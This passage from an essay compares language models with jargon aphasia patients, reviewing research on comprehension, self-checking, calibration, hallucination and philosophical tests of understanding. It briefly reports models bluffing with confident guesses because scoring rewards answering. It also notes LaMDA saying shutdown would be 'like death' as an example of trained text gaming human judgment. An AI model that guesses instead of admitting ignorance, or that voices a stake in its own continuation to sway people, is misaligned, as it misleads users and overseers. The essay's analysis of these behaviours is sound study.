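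They also measured the probability Llama 2 gave to "yes" and "no" instead of using its written answers. The right answer was more probable for all 40 questions, yet Dentella and colleagues had marked a third of the same model's replies wrong. A similar dispute had already arisen over grammar. When researchers asked models whether sentences were correct, the models tended to say yes to everything. *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities of correct and incorrect sentences instead, and the bias disappeared in all but one model. A model's written answer can therefore be less accurate than the information it has, much as a jargon speaker's words can be a poor guide to what the speaker knows.

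### Writing an answer and choosing one

For people, recognising a good answer is usually easier than producing one. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models are different, because training rewards them directly for producing text like an expert's and only indirectly for understanding it. In their notation, *g* is performance at generating and *u* is performance at understanding. For a given task, the hypothesis is that

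if *g*(human) = *g*(model), then *u*(human) − *u*(model) > *ε*

where *ε* is some reasonably large gap. In other words, a person who writes as well as the model should understand more than the model does.

Researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 sets of language tasks, such as continuing a dialogue or summarising an article. Each model wrote its own answer, which people marked as acceptable or not, and then tried to choose the right answer from a list. On ten of the 13 sets, at least one model beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing them. GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article every time when the alternatives were on other subjects, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. People stayed accurate with both kinds of alternatives.

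West and colleagues also asked the models about text the models had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who build a house after years of "sketching designs", and then answered that the friends had sketched only one design. This looks like the split between fluency and comprehension in jargon aphasia, except that the story made sense.

The comparison is uneven in two ways. Many summaries of an article can be acceptable, but the multiple-choice test accepted only one, so choosing a summary was a stricter task than writing one. The researchers also tested people only on the models' text, and assumed that they would answer questions about their own stories almost perfectly. That is plausible for a short story, but it means the human side of the paradox rests partly on an assumption.

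### Defining a rhyme and writing one

A teacher who hears a student define a haiku correctly will usually assume that the student can recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few consistent ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the poems wrong. A few well-chosen questions can therefore expose the mistake.

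A person's interpretation of a concept determines whether they count each possible example or statement as valid or invalid. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions for which any human interpretation that is correct on the set is correct everywhere. A model has Potemkin understanding if it gets the keystone right but still gets something else wrong. (The name comes from the fake villages said to have impressed travellers in Russia.) An exam made for people can therefore overrate a model, because the model may misunderstand the concept in ways that no examiner thought to test.

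The researchers used definitions as keystones and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they failed in 40% of cases when asked to write an example of it and in 40% when asked to edit one. When asked whether something was an example, they were wrong about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. (The published figure is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 would mean guessing.) GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and when asked, it said that the word did not rhyme.

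Many people would not accept one definition as proof of understanding, even from a student, so Mancoridis and colleagues also required correct answers to several questions about examples. This made the models' later answers only slightly more reliable. A more serious objection is that people might fail some of these tasks too. The researchers rejected this by pointing to examples where the model's mistake seemed too basic for a person to make, but they did not give the tasks to people. Some of the psychology questions asked whether Reddit posts showed a particular bias, and someone who can define the bias might still get several of those wrong.

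Still, clinicians have good reason to accept the general point. The woman with the isolated speech area could finish a proverb, but nobody took this as a sign that she understood it.

The 2025 study also tested whether models' judgments were consistent with their own writing. A model wrote an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, did so less than 2% of the time.

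*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) repeated this kind of test using 491 concepts and ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the average was 0.89 for examples and 0.67 for non-examples. The mean of the two is 0.78, the same as the 2025 models' average on that scale. But the concepts were different, and GPT-4o, the least consistent model in 2025, now scored close to 1 on several tests. Such scores seem to depend heavily on the choice of concepts and wording, which makes them a poor way to track progress.

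One of the new tests asked a model to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then to answer it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, which was not distinguishable from chance. Either it wrote a faulty question or it could not answer a sound one, and most people who could answer the original question would find both tasks easy.

However, a model that agrees with its own answers may still be wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more consistent models more often repeated medical mistakes that doctors had identified. They compared only ten models, so some other difference between the models could easily explain this, and within a single model, consistency on a subject did not predict mistakes on it. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a model's approval of its own work as a check. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads will look consistent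 on many of these tests.

### Bad reasons for a right answer

Researchers need text with known faults to find out what models miss. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (*An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, 2026) took mathematics problems with correct solutions and spoiled the reasoning without changing the final answer. They shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, removed from the problem a fact that the solution relied on, or replaced the argument with a circular one. Nine models and 195 people then solved problems and graded solutions from 0 to 3. Any grade below 3 counted as right for a flawed solution.

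| Task | Nine models, correct | People, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Grading a sound solution | 90.5% or more | 83.1% |
| Grading a flawed solution with a wrong answer | 97.4% or more | 80.3% |
| Grading a flawed solution with a right answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

The models did well at everything except the last task. OpenAI's o1 scored lowest on it, GPT-5 got 51.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best with 83.4%, so newer models are much better at it. People graded solutions faster than they solved problems, whereas the models wrote more when grading these flawed solutions than when solving the problems.

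In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the student must find the number of trucks. In the circular solution, the answer is 20 because the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" requires it. GPT-6 Astra gave this solution full marks. It dismissed the invented principles as unnecessary and credited the student with the equation *t* + 2*t* = 60, which the student had not written. A generous listener may read sense into jargon in the same way. However, the solution does include the fact that 20 and its double make 60, and a lenient teacher might accept that.

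Missing steps are also debatable as flaws, because a reader who can fill one in may not think it serious, and people did little better than chance at catching them. People also had only the easier, school-level problems, while the models had harder ones too and did worse on them. The gap between models and people is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests. But the instructions explained with examples that solutions should lose marks for such flaws, and most of the models still gave many flawed solutions full marks.

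Sun and colleagues think the models are swayed by the right answer. According to the written reasoning, or the summary of it that some companies provide, a model often solved the problem itself, saw that the answers matched, and then overlooked the flaw or made an excuse for it. Such reasoning is not always a faithful record of how a model reached its verdict, so the researchers also looked inside four models whose weights are public. They did this in three steps:

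1. Train a probe, a simple program that reads the numbers inside the network and estimates whether the solution is sound, on cases that the model graded correctly. In one model, GPT-oss-20B, the probe was right about 89% of the time on new cases of this kind.
2. Apply the probe to flawed solutions that had fooled the model. It now did worse than chance. As the model wrote out its reasoning, the probe's estimate that the solution was sound rose from about 50% to over 80%.
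3. Add one to the final answer in the solutions that had fooled the models, and leave the reasoning alone. Between half and 87% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model.

The last result shows how much the models' approval had depended on the answer. It doesn't show that they had found the flaw in the reasoning, because a wrong answer is itself a good reason to reject a solution. The second result matters more for the comparison with patients. When a model didn't report a flaw, it had usually not detected one. As far as the probe could tell, its internal state resembled its state after reading a sound solution.

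### A model's own mistakes

In these tests, the mistakes were in other people's work. *RiddleBench* (2025), a set of reasoning puzzles, also tests whether a model can judge its own work. It reports that the open model QwQ 32B caught the error in only 17.3% of its own flawed solutions and failed to identify it in 67.7%. When the model judged another model's flawed reasoning, it succeeded 44.1% of the time. Maher and colleagues' jargon aphasia patient likewise noticed more errors in a recording of the examiner than in a recording of himself.

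Both results could occur without the judge favoring its own work. A model's own mistakes may be harder for it to detect because whatever led it to make them can also lead it to accept them. QwQ 32B is also only one model, and an old one by late 2026 standards. West and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models found mistakes in their own output, such as references they had made up. Self-correction is much easier when something outside the model checks the output, as Lean did for the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

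Models also tend to accept bad text more readily than they reject it. *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024) found that ChatGPT-4 judged whether sentences were grammatical more accurately than people overall, largely because it did so well on the grammatical ones. It was less accurate than people on ungrammatical sentences, and it got worse when the researchers repeated the question.

### Calibration

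A model might fail to find a particular error and still have some idea of how likely it is to be wrong. Statisticians call a forecaster calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions, and that we can read off how confident it is in each answer. If it is calibrated, the results will look like this:

| Confidence | Questions | Right | Wrong |
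|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |

A calibrated model can still be inaccurate, and this one gets 25 questions wrong, but its confidence is useful. If it answered only the first 50 questions and said "I don't know" to the rest, it would make five mistakes instead of 25, but it would also lose 30 right answers.

Models do have information about whether their answers are right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and can assess their own answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after learning to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards good answers.

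Kalai and colleagues explain that a model may still state a falsehood with confidence partly because of its training text. A stranger's birthday follows no general rule, so a model can learn it only from a text that mentions it. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated model that has only learned to predict text will have an error rate on such facts at least about as high as the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

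But a model could say "I don't know", and the way developers score models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. In the example above, a model that answers everything scores 75, and a model that answers only when it is 90% sure scores 45. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The expected score from answering with confidence *p* is then

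*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, each mistake costs three points. The model that answers everything now scores 75 − 75 = 0, while the cautious one scores 45 − 15 = 30.

According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human ratings can also encourage models to guess, because raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hesitant one. In West and colleagues' study, people who preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones often mentioned the length and elegant style of GPT-4's answers.

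As an example of the result, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three tries it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls. Each answer looked like a fact on its own, but anyone who saw all three would conclude that the model did not know.

### How often models guess

*AA-Omniscience*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures this habit with 6,000 factual questions in six fields. The hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model did not answer correctly where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the firm's leaderboard, reported as 4% in October.

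If two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, the one with a rate of 59% gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 questions, while the one with a rate of 4% gives about two wrong answers and declines 38. A user who cannot check the answers would much prefer the second model, but a test that counts only right answers would score them the same.

A model could reach a rate of 0% by declining every question, so the rate doesn't measure knowledge. For this reason, the firm also publishes an overall score that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. Both knowledge and caution affect this score. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 68% right, but puts Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of it overall, with 54 points to 46. A score of zero means a model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*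 reports that only four of the first 40 models tested scored above zero.

A model may also answer wrongly because it has confidently learned a common misconception, not because it is guessing. Instructing it to decline when unsure would not help in such cases. We cannot distinguish these errors from bluffing by the rate alone.

### Unaware patients and overconfident models

Models resemble some jargon speakers quite closely in that both can have a relevant skill and still fail to notice errors. RMM understood nearly every word she heard but never tried to correct her own speech, and models that can solve almost any school problem approve bad solutions to the same problems. The resemblance is closest for the flawed solutions that fooled the models. Marshall, Robson and colleagues thought that CM missed his naming errors because the signal that should have alerted him was too weak, and Sun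 and colleagues' probe found no usable signal in the models.

In sentence comprehension, by contrast, the parallel with jargon aphasia mostly no longer holds. The failures that Dentella and colleagues recorded were in models from 2023 and early 2024. Newer models still have trouble applying concepts and judging arguments, though less consistently.

The parallel also fails when a model guesses. A model may have a usable signal that its answer is probably wrong and give the answer anyway, because training has rewarded answering more than not answering. Nothing suggests that K.C. suspected "bandicks" was wrong and said it as a guess. A listener who timed his pauses could have used them as a warning, but K.C. could not use them that way himself.

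Developers can change how readily a model guesses. According to Artificial Analysis, the hallucination rate fell from 92% in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without any loss of accuracy. If the newer model had declined more questions at random, it would have lost many right answers too. This suggests that it could tell to some extent which answers were doubtful, although it may also have been able to answer more questions correctly to begin with. T.K. also learned to hesitate and to refuse to name a picture, but only over many months, as he recovered his words.

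## If fluency is weak evidence of understanding, what is stronger evidence?

An observation is evidence of understanding if it would be less likely without understanding. Fluent talk from a stranger is strong evidence by this standard, because few people who talk easily fail to understand. Developers train language models to write fluently, so a model's fluent text is weak evidence, since we would expect it whether or not the model understood anything.

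### Odds and likelihood ratios

Statisticians express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the speaker understands) / P(observation, if the speaker does not)

A ratio of 1 means the observation is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 means it counts against understanding. The odds of understanding after the observation are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio. Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*). All the numbers in this table are invented.

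| Observation | Odds before | Chance with understanding | Chance without | Ratio | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person speaks fluently | 99 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 1,881 to 1 | 99.95% |
| A model trained to be fluent writes fluently | 1 to 4 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.255 to 1 | 20% |
| The same model then solves a novel problem | 0.255 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 60 | 15.3 to 1 | 94% |

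We were already 99% sure about the person before they spoke, so the first row makes fluency look like stronger evidence than it is. In a fairer comparison, where both start at 20% (odds of 1 to 4), fluency would raise the probability to 83% for the person but only to 20.3% for the model.

The 0.05 comes from assuming that one in twenty people who don't comprehend a language can still speak it fluently, as LR did. Among people with jargon aphasia, the ratio is 1, because they all speak fluently, including GF, who understood nearly every word she heard. A clinician who knows the diagnosis therefore learns nothing about comprehension from the patient's fluency.

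In the last row, a model that understands still fails four times in ten. Success is strong evidence of understanding only because a model without understanding would almost never succeed. The calculation also assumes that 0.6 and 0.01 are the chances of success for models already known to be fluent. A second problem of the same kind would add less evidence than the first, because a model that had found a trick for one could probably use it on the other.

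Most disagreements about models are about the 0.01, the probability that a model without understanding would solve the problem. Someone who puts it at 30% gets a ratio of 2, and should end up 34% confident that the model understands, instead of 94%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* notes that scientists often agree on such likelihoods, but when they don't, we have to keep track of whose likelihoods we are using. It also describes likelihoodism, a school of thought that accepts these comparisons only when the likelihoods are completely objective, which nobody's likelihoods for understanding are.

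Researchers have at least tried to estimate likelihood ratios for consciousness. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) combines many indicators and arrives at about 28 for humans, 4.6 for chickens and 0.43 for the language models of 2024. A ratio of 0.43 would lower a 50% probability to about 30%. These figures don't apply to understanding, since a chicken may well be conscious without understanding language.

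### The same words from different speakers

Suppose two people in Budapest ask, in perfect Hungarian, where the station is. One grew up there, and the other has practised the sentence from a phrasebook. The sentence is good evidence that the first person knows Hungarian, but almost no evidence about the second, who would have said it without knowing the language. How they respond to the answer is a better test. If a passer-by says that the station is closed and points out the tram stop, the tourist may not understand and still walk to the station.

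Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 philosophy paper, gives an example from chess. Jones, who is not a genius, plays two grandmasters at once, as white on one board and black on the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Anyone watching only one board would see Jones play brilliantly. Once we know his method, the same moves are no evidence of his intelligence.

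In an essay on AI and feelings reproduced by York University's news site, YFile (2023), the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe a similar difficulty, which they call the "gaming problem". LaMDA, a Google language model, wrote to an engineer that being turned off "would be exactly like death for me". This would be evidence of fear if a person said it, but LaMDA was trained on text full of believable descriptions of feelings, so it could produce such words without feeling anything. Gaming does not require an intention to deceive. For example, a robotic patient at Imperial College London makes pained faces when trainee doctors press on it, though nobody built it to fool them. Researchers can look for many different signs of feeling in an octopus, because octopuses have not learned from human text what people find persuasive. Birch (2024), in *Testing for Sentience in AI*,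 argues that this strategy fails for a system with information about all the signs. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) is more hopeful about groups of signs from independent sources, though it accepts that nobody has fully solved the problem. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"* points out that people's bad reasons for attributing consciousness to chatbots do not show that chatbots lack it. Understanding is harder to fake than feeling in one respect, because a proof checker's result does not depend on how convincing the proof sounds.

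Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, adds that people's reports of their experiences are useful to scientists partly because of what else we know about people, including their brains, behaviour and development. Fluency is likewise evidence of understanding partly because of what else we know about the speaker. When a healthy adult speaks well, we also know that they learned the language among people and objects, and that they probably act sensibly.

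### Can text alone teach meaning?

People assign different likelihoods partly because they have different ideas of what understanding is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of language technology researchers, about half of whom agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguish form, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which connects form to something outside language. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker could intend to communicate with it. They describe understanding as getting from *e* to *i*. They argue that a system that has only ever received expressions has no way to learn what speakers intend to communicate with them.

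They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that has never seen either island taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It manages small talk well. When A explains how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to reply that way to similar messages, and A is satisfied. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

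Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear question, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models would do far better, but people have written so much about surviving bear attacks that a system could produce useful advice after learning only what such advice looks like.

The argument also covers fewer models than it once did. Bender and Koller limit it to systems trained only to predict strings of symbols, and they accept that pictures, records of successful conversations and some labelled exercises could supply part of what such training lacks. Developers now train many models on images, people's ratings and tasks with checkable results. Someone could still doubt that a rating connects the word "coconut" to coconuts, but they would need a further argument.

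People with jargon aphasia learned their language in the ordinary way, surrounded by the things it describes, so their condition doesn't support the claim that meaning can't be learned from form alone. It supports a smaller point in the octopus story, that A finds sense in the reply about the catapult because she is looking for it. Butterworth's helpers did the same when they worked out what K.C. might have meant. Bender and Koller's definition also fits GF rather well, since she could work out what someone else meant by an expression but couldn't find an expression for what she meant herself.

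Bender and Koller name a result that would seem to contradict their conclusion. Some translation systems learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with nothing to indicate which sentences match. If these became as accurate as systems trained on matching translations, that would look like learning meaning from form. But Bender and Koller immediately suggest another reading, that accurate translation may not require understanding. If they can explain away success like this, translation is not much of a test. Their example from programming is better. Someone trains a model on programs in the language Java, without any examples of what the programs do, then asks it to run one. They expect it to fail, so success ought to change their minds. (The test would need carefully filtered text, since public code often includes checks that state what a program should output for a given input.)

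### Meaning as a web of concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that the octopus story assumes, rather than proves, that meaning comes from reference, the link between a word and a thing in the world. But we understand "justice" without being able to point to it, and "perpetual motion machine" even though none can exist.

A postage stamp could be made of clear glass, be too small to see, or exist only as an online record, so nobody learns the concept by seeing every possible stamp. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. Piantadosi and Hill call the concept's relations to other concepts, such as payment and delivery, its conceptual role. When people invented credit cards, everyone who understood "stamp" could see at once that they might buy stamps with one.

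They think text can reveal these roles because people's concepts shaped what people wrote. In the same way, a physicist can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, because gravity produced those movements. They don't claim that a model's concepts are complete. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, which is a real gap, but people had a meaningful concept of water before they knew its chemical formula.

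Evidence from aphasia fits this view. Soon after his stroke, T.K. could name very few pictures but was good at matching them by meaning, so his concepts were still mostly connected to one another even when he could no longer find the words for them. LR did poorly on the same matching test, so the connections themselves seem to have been damaged. But Bender and Koller can accept all of this, because T.K. had spent a lifetime seeing and handling the things in the pictures. His case shows that concepts can survive the loss of words, but it doesn't show that anyone can acquire concepts from words alone.

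Piantadosi and Hill say that we can't tell what a model means from its design or training text, only from how its internal states relate to one another. If those states related in the wrong way, Piantadosi and Hill should change their minds about whether the model understands. Suppose that a model wrote fluently about stamps, but teaching it about a new form of payment didn't change what it inferred about buying them. It would have learned sentences about stamps without the relations to other concepts that are supposed to give those sentences meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes a similar view to the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, who thinks researchers should settle the question by examining models' representations, not by thought experiment alone.

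### Words that refer without the speaker's help

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, offer another argument that language models' words can refer. In their example, Luke, a logic student, has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, and it was wrong. He texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." It was Gödel who proved this. Luke has still said something false about Peano, even though his one substantial belief about Peano is mistaken. By contrast, if ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it wouldn't be about anyone.

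According to Mandelkern and Linzen, the difference is that Luke got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, but they still mean elms when they say "elm". A model learns from text with the same history, so its words may refer to things it has never encountered. That depends on whether the model belongs to the community in the relevant sense, which may require at least an implicit intention to use words as other people do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have such an intention.

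They also distinguish between what a word refers to and what the speaker refers to. Semantic jargon illustrates the difference. The patient who called a salad a "federation" used a word that refers to federations, whatever he was trying to say. K.C.'s "bandicks", which has no history of use, refers to nothing. But a word's reference reveals little about whether the speaker understands it. If a history of use is enough to make a word refer, the word refers even when the speaker has no idea what it means.

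Mandelkern and Linzen's account suggests an experiment, though they don't propose one. A person who has always called beeches "elms" will usually accept correction from a botanist, because they were trying to use the word as everyone else does. Suppose a model had learned the same mistake and was then shown how botanists use the word. If it changed its usage across many sentences, that would be a reason to place it nearer to Luke, whereas continuing to treat its own usage as the standard would be a reason to place it nearer to the ants.

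### Could any behaviour be enough?

Some philosophers think no conversation, however good, could prove that a machine understands. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but people pass him Chinese stories and questions, along with rules in English for matching symbols to other symbols by their shapes. He follows the rules to produce answers that look like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't know what the stories are about. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, since he could run any program and still understand nothing.

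A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room, including its rules and scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. His answer assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, no part of him does. Aphasia gives a small reason to doubt this. Geschwind's patients obeyed some commands but not others, so a brain can use the meaning of an instruction for one purpose but not another. But this falls far short of showing that a set of memorised rules understands Chinese.

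Block's argument is about intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason at all. He imagines programmers who list every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin that way, picks one, and prints the next line. It could talk about anything for an hour, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The cleverness in its replies belongs to the programmers, who thought of them all in advance.

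The list would be enormous. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and a conversation contains 100 of them, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible sequences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is using it to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly.

Block's list is not enough to make behaviour worthless as evidence. Nobody could store it, so the chance that a real computer is using it is effectively zero. If a computer talks sensibly for an hour about subjects its makers could not have foreseen, we can rule out that explanation, but we can't yet rule out one that needs less storage. Block suggests combining a shorter list with the tricks of ELIZA, a 1960s program that answered any sentence containing "father" with something like "What else comes to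 mind when you think of your father?" One reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, reveals its lack of intelligence.

Neither Searle's room nor the list closely resembles a person with jargon aphasia, because both give sensible answers. LR failed simple comprehension tests, whereas the room would pass any test made up of questions in Chinese. The patients are therefore not examples of people who pass every test without understanding.

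Block would change his mind about a particular machine if he learned how it worked. He says a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could have its own intelligence, even if people built it and it didn't work the way human brains do. Searle thinks machines can understand, since he counts brains as machines, but only if they have causal powers equal to those of the brain. He would not accept a test score or a description of the program as evidence that a machine has them. For someone who holds his view strictly, solving a novel problem has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a program could produce the solution whether or not the machine understood.

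### Mechanisms of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look for understanding in models' internal workings. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts are connected, and they describe three kinds of understanding, each dependent on a different sort of mechanism.

| Kind | What the model connects | Mechanism |
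|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing | A "feature", or direction in the model's activity, that stands for it |
| State-of-the-world | Things and the facts about them | Learned links between features, which the model may update as a situation changes |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A compact "circuit" that applies the rule |

Their main example of a feature is a direction that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's 2024 model. It became active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in any of several languages, when a text described the bridge without naming it, and when the model received a picture of it. Only that bridge produced the strongest activity, so the feature didn't stand for bridges or landmarks in general.

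A pattern can appear when the bridge is mentioned without affecting what the model writes, so the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum. The model would ordinarily have said that it had no physical form. When asked about its form now, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour and suspension cables. Changing the feature had changed the answer, as the researchers would expect if it represented the bridge.

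A model can store a fact about the bridge as a connection from this feature to another. In a simplified version, a strong connection from "Golden Gate Bridge" to "in San Francisco" activates the second feature whenever the first is active. Real models spread such connections over many units, and one unit may be part of many features.

Beckmann and Queloz cite "grokking" as evidence that networks can go beyond memorised facts. In grokking, a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then suddenly becomes good at examples it has never seen. This change usually makes the network simpler inside.

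Clock arithmetic shows why this matters. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. There are 144 sums of two hours, counting 9 + 5 and 5 + 9 separately. Suppose a network trains on 100 of them. If it has only memorised these, it must guess the other 44, and its chance of getting them all right is (1/12)⁴⁴, or less than one in 10⁴⁷. A network that has found the rule will get them all right. But a network that has learned only that order doesn't matter can answer 9 + 5 after seeing 5 + 9, so a careful tester would leave both out of training.

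Beckmann and Queloz don't claim that models always work in such sophisticated ways. The same model may complete one sentence from a memorised fragment and another by using a rule, so they ask which mechanism produced a particular answer. Most people can also finish a proverb without thinking about it, as the woman with the isolated speech area did, and this doesn't count against their understanding of other sentences. Jargon aphasia otherwise does little to support Beckmann and Queloz's view, because nobody could inspect or adjust the mechanisms behind K.C.'s speech in such detail.

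Beckmann and Queloz's case would be much weaker if the features turned out to be products of the tools used to find them. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network trained to represent a model's activity as a small number of active features. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that these features sometimes fail on new text or reflect statistical accidents. They would have to give up much of their argument if researchers repeatedly altered features and couldn't predict the results.

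### Four kinds of evidence compared

A system that understands nothing is less likely to show any of the following than to produce fluent text. How much less likely depends on how carefully researchers rule out other explanations.

| Observation | Why it is hard to produce without understanding | How it could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The system solves a new kind of problem | A memorised answer will not fit | The problem resembles a familiar one, or has a shortcut |
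| Its answers stay the same when the question is reworded | Matching on exact words would give different answers | It has learned the same mistake for every wording |
| It succeeds when it acts | A plausible but wrong action fails | It follows a fixed routine |
| Altering an internal representation has the predicted effects | An accidental pattern would have no such effects | The change affects how the system writes, not what it infers |

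Consistency is the weakest of the four on its own. Block's machine could be perfectly consistent if its programmers were careful, and real models can be consistently wrong. Inconsistency is more informative. If a model answers yes to "Did Mary deceive Lucy?" and no to "Was Lucy deceived by Mary?", it has probably not worked out who deceived whom. But people also contradict themselves when they are tired or a question is confusing, so one contradiction is not decisive.

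Success on new problems can be very strong evidence of understanding, but it is hard to establish that a problem is new to a model trained on much of what people have published. One way to check is to change a familiar problem so that its usual answer becomes wrong, as in the black hole problem that required four dimensions instead of five. A model that relies on memory should then give the usual answer, while one that follows the reasoning should not. Even then, success shows understanding only of that subject, and a model that is excellent at black hole problems could still fail to see that a friend's polite answer was a refusal.

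Action is a useful test because the result doesn't depend on a generous listener. A may read sense into a compliment about her catapult, but she can't stop the bear with advice that doesn't work. Brother John's actions at the Swiss hotel revealed far more than his words could have, but they were evidence that he understood hotels and restaurants, not language. A test of language comprehension has to make the right action depend on the wording. An instruction such as "put the cup you moved first behind the one you haven't touched" would work if the situation offered no other clues to the answer. A thermostat also acts successfully, as Searle would point out, but it does only one thing and can't follow a new instruction given in a sentence.

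Internal evidence is the most direct answer to Block because it can distinguish a stored reply from a method of working one out, but it is also the easiest to overinterpret. Steering made models write more like people with Wernicke's aphasia, but it did not show that the models had lost comprehension. Forcing the bridge feature to ten times its maximum is similarly crude. It shows that the feature affects what the model writes about the bridge, but reveals much less about how the model uses the feature in ordinary reasoning.

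A more demanding experiment would combine internal changes with new questions. Researchers could find the model's link between the Golden Gate Bridge and San Francisco, write down their predictions, and then change the link so that the model placed the bridge in Chicago. If the link is part of a connected picture of the world, the model's answers should also put the bridge in Illinois and in a different time zone, and direct visitors who want to swim nearby to Lake Michigan. If the researchers had changed only a memorised phrase, the model would answer "Chicago" when asked for the city but still direct those visitors to the Pacific.
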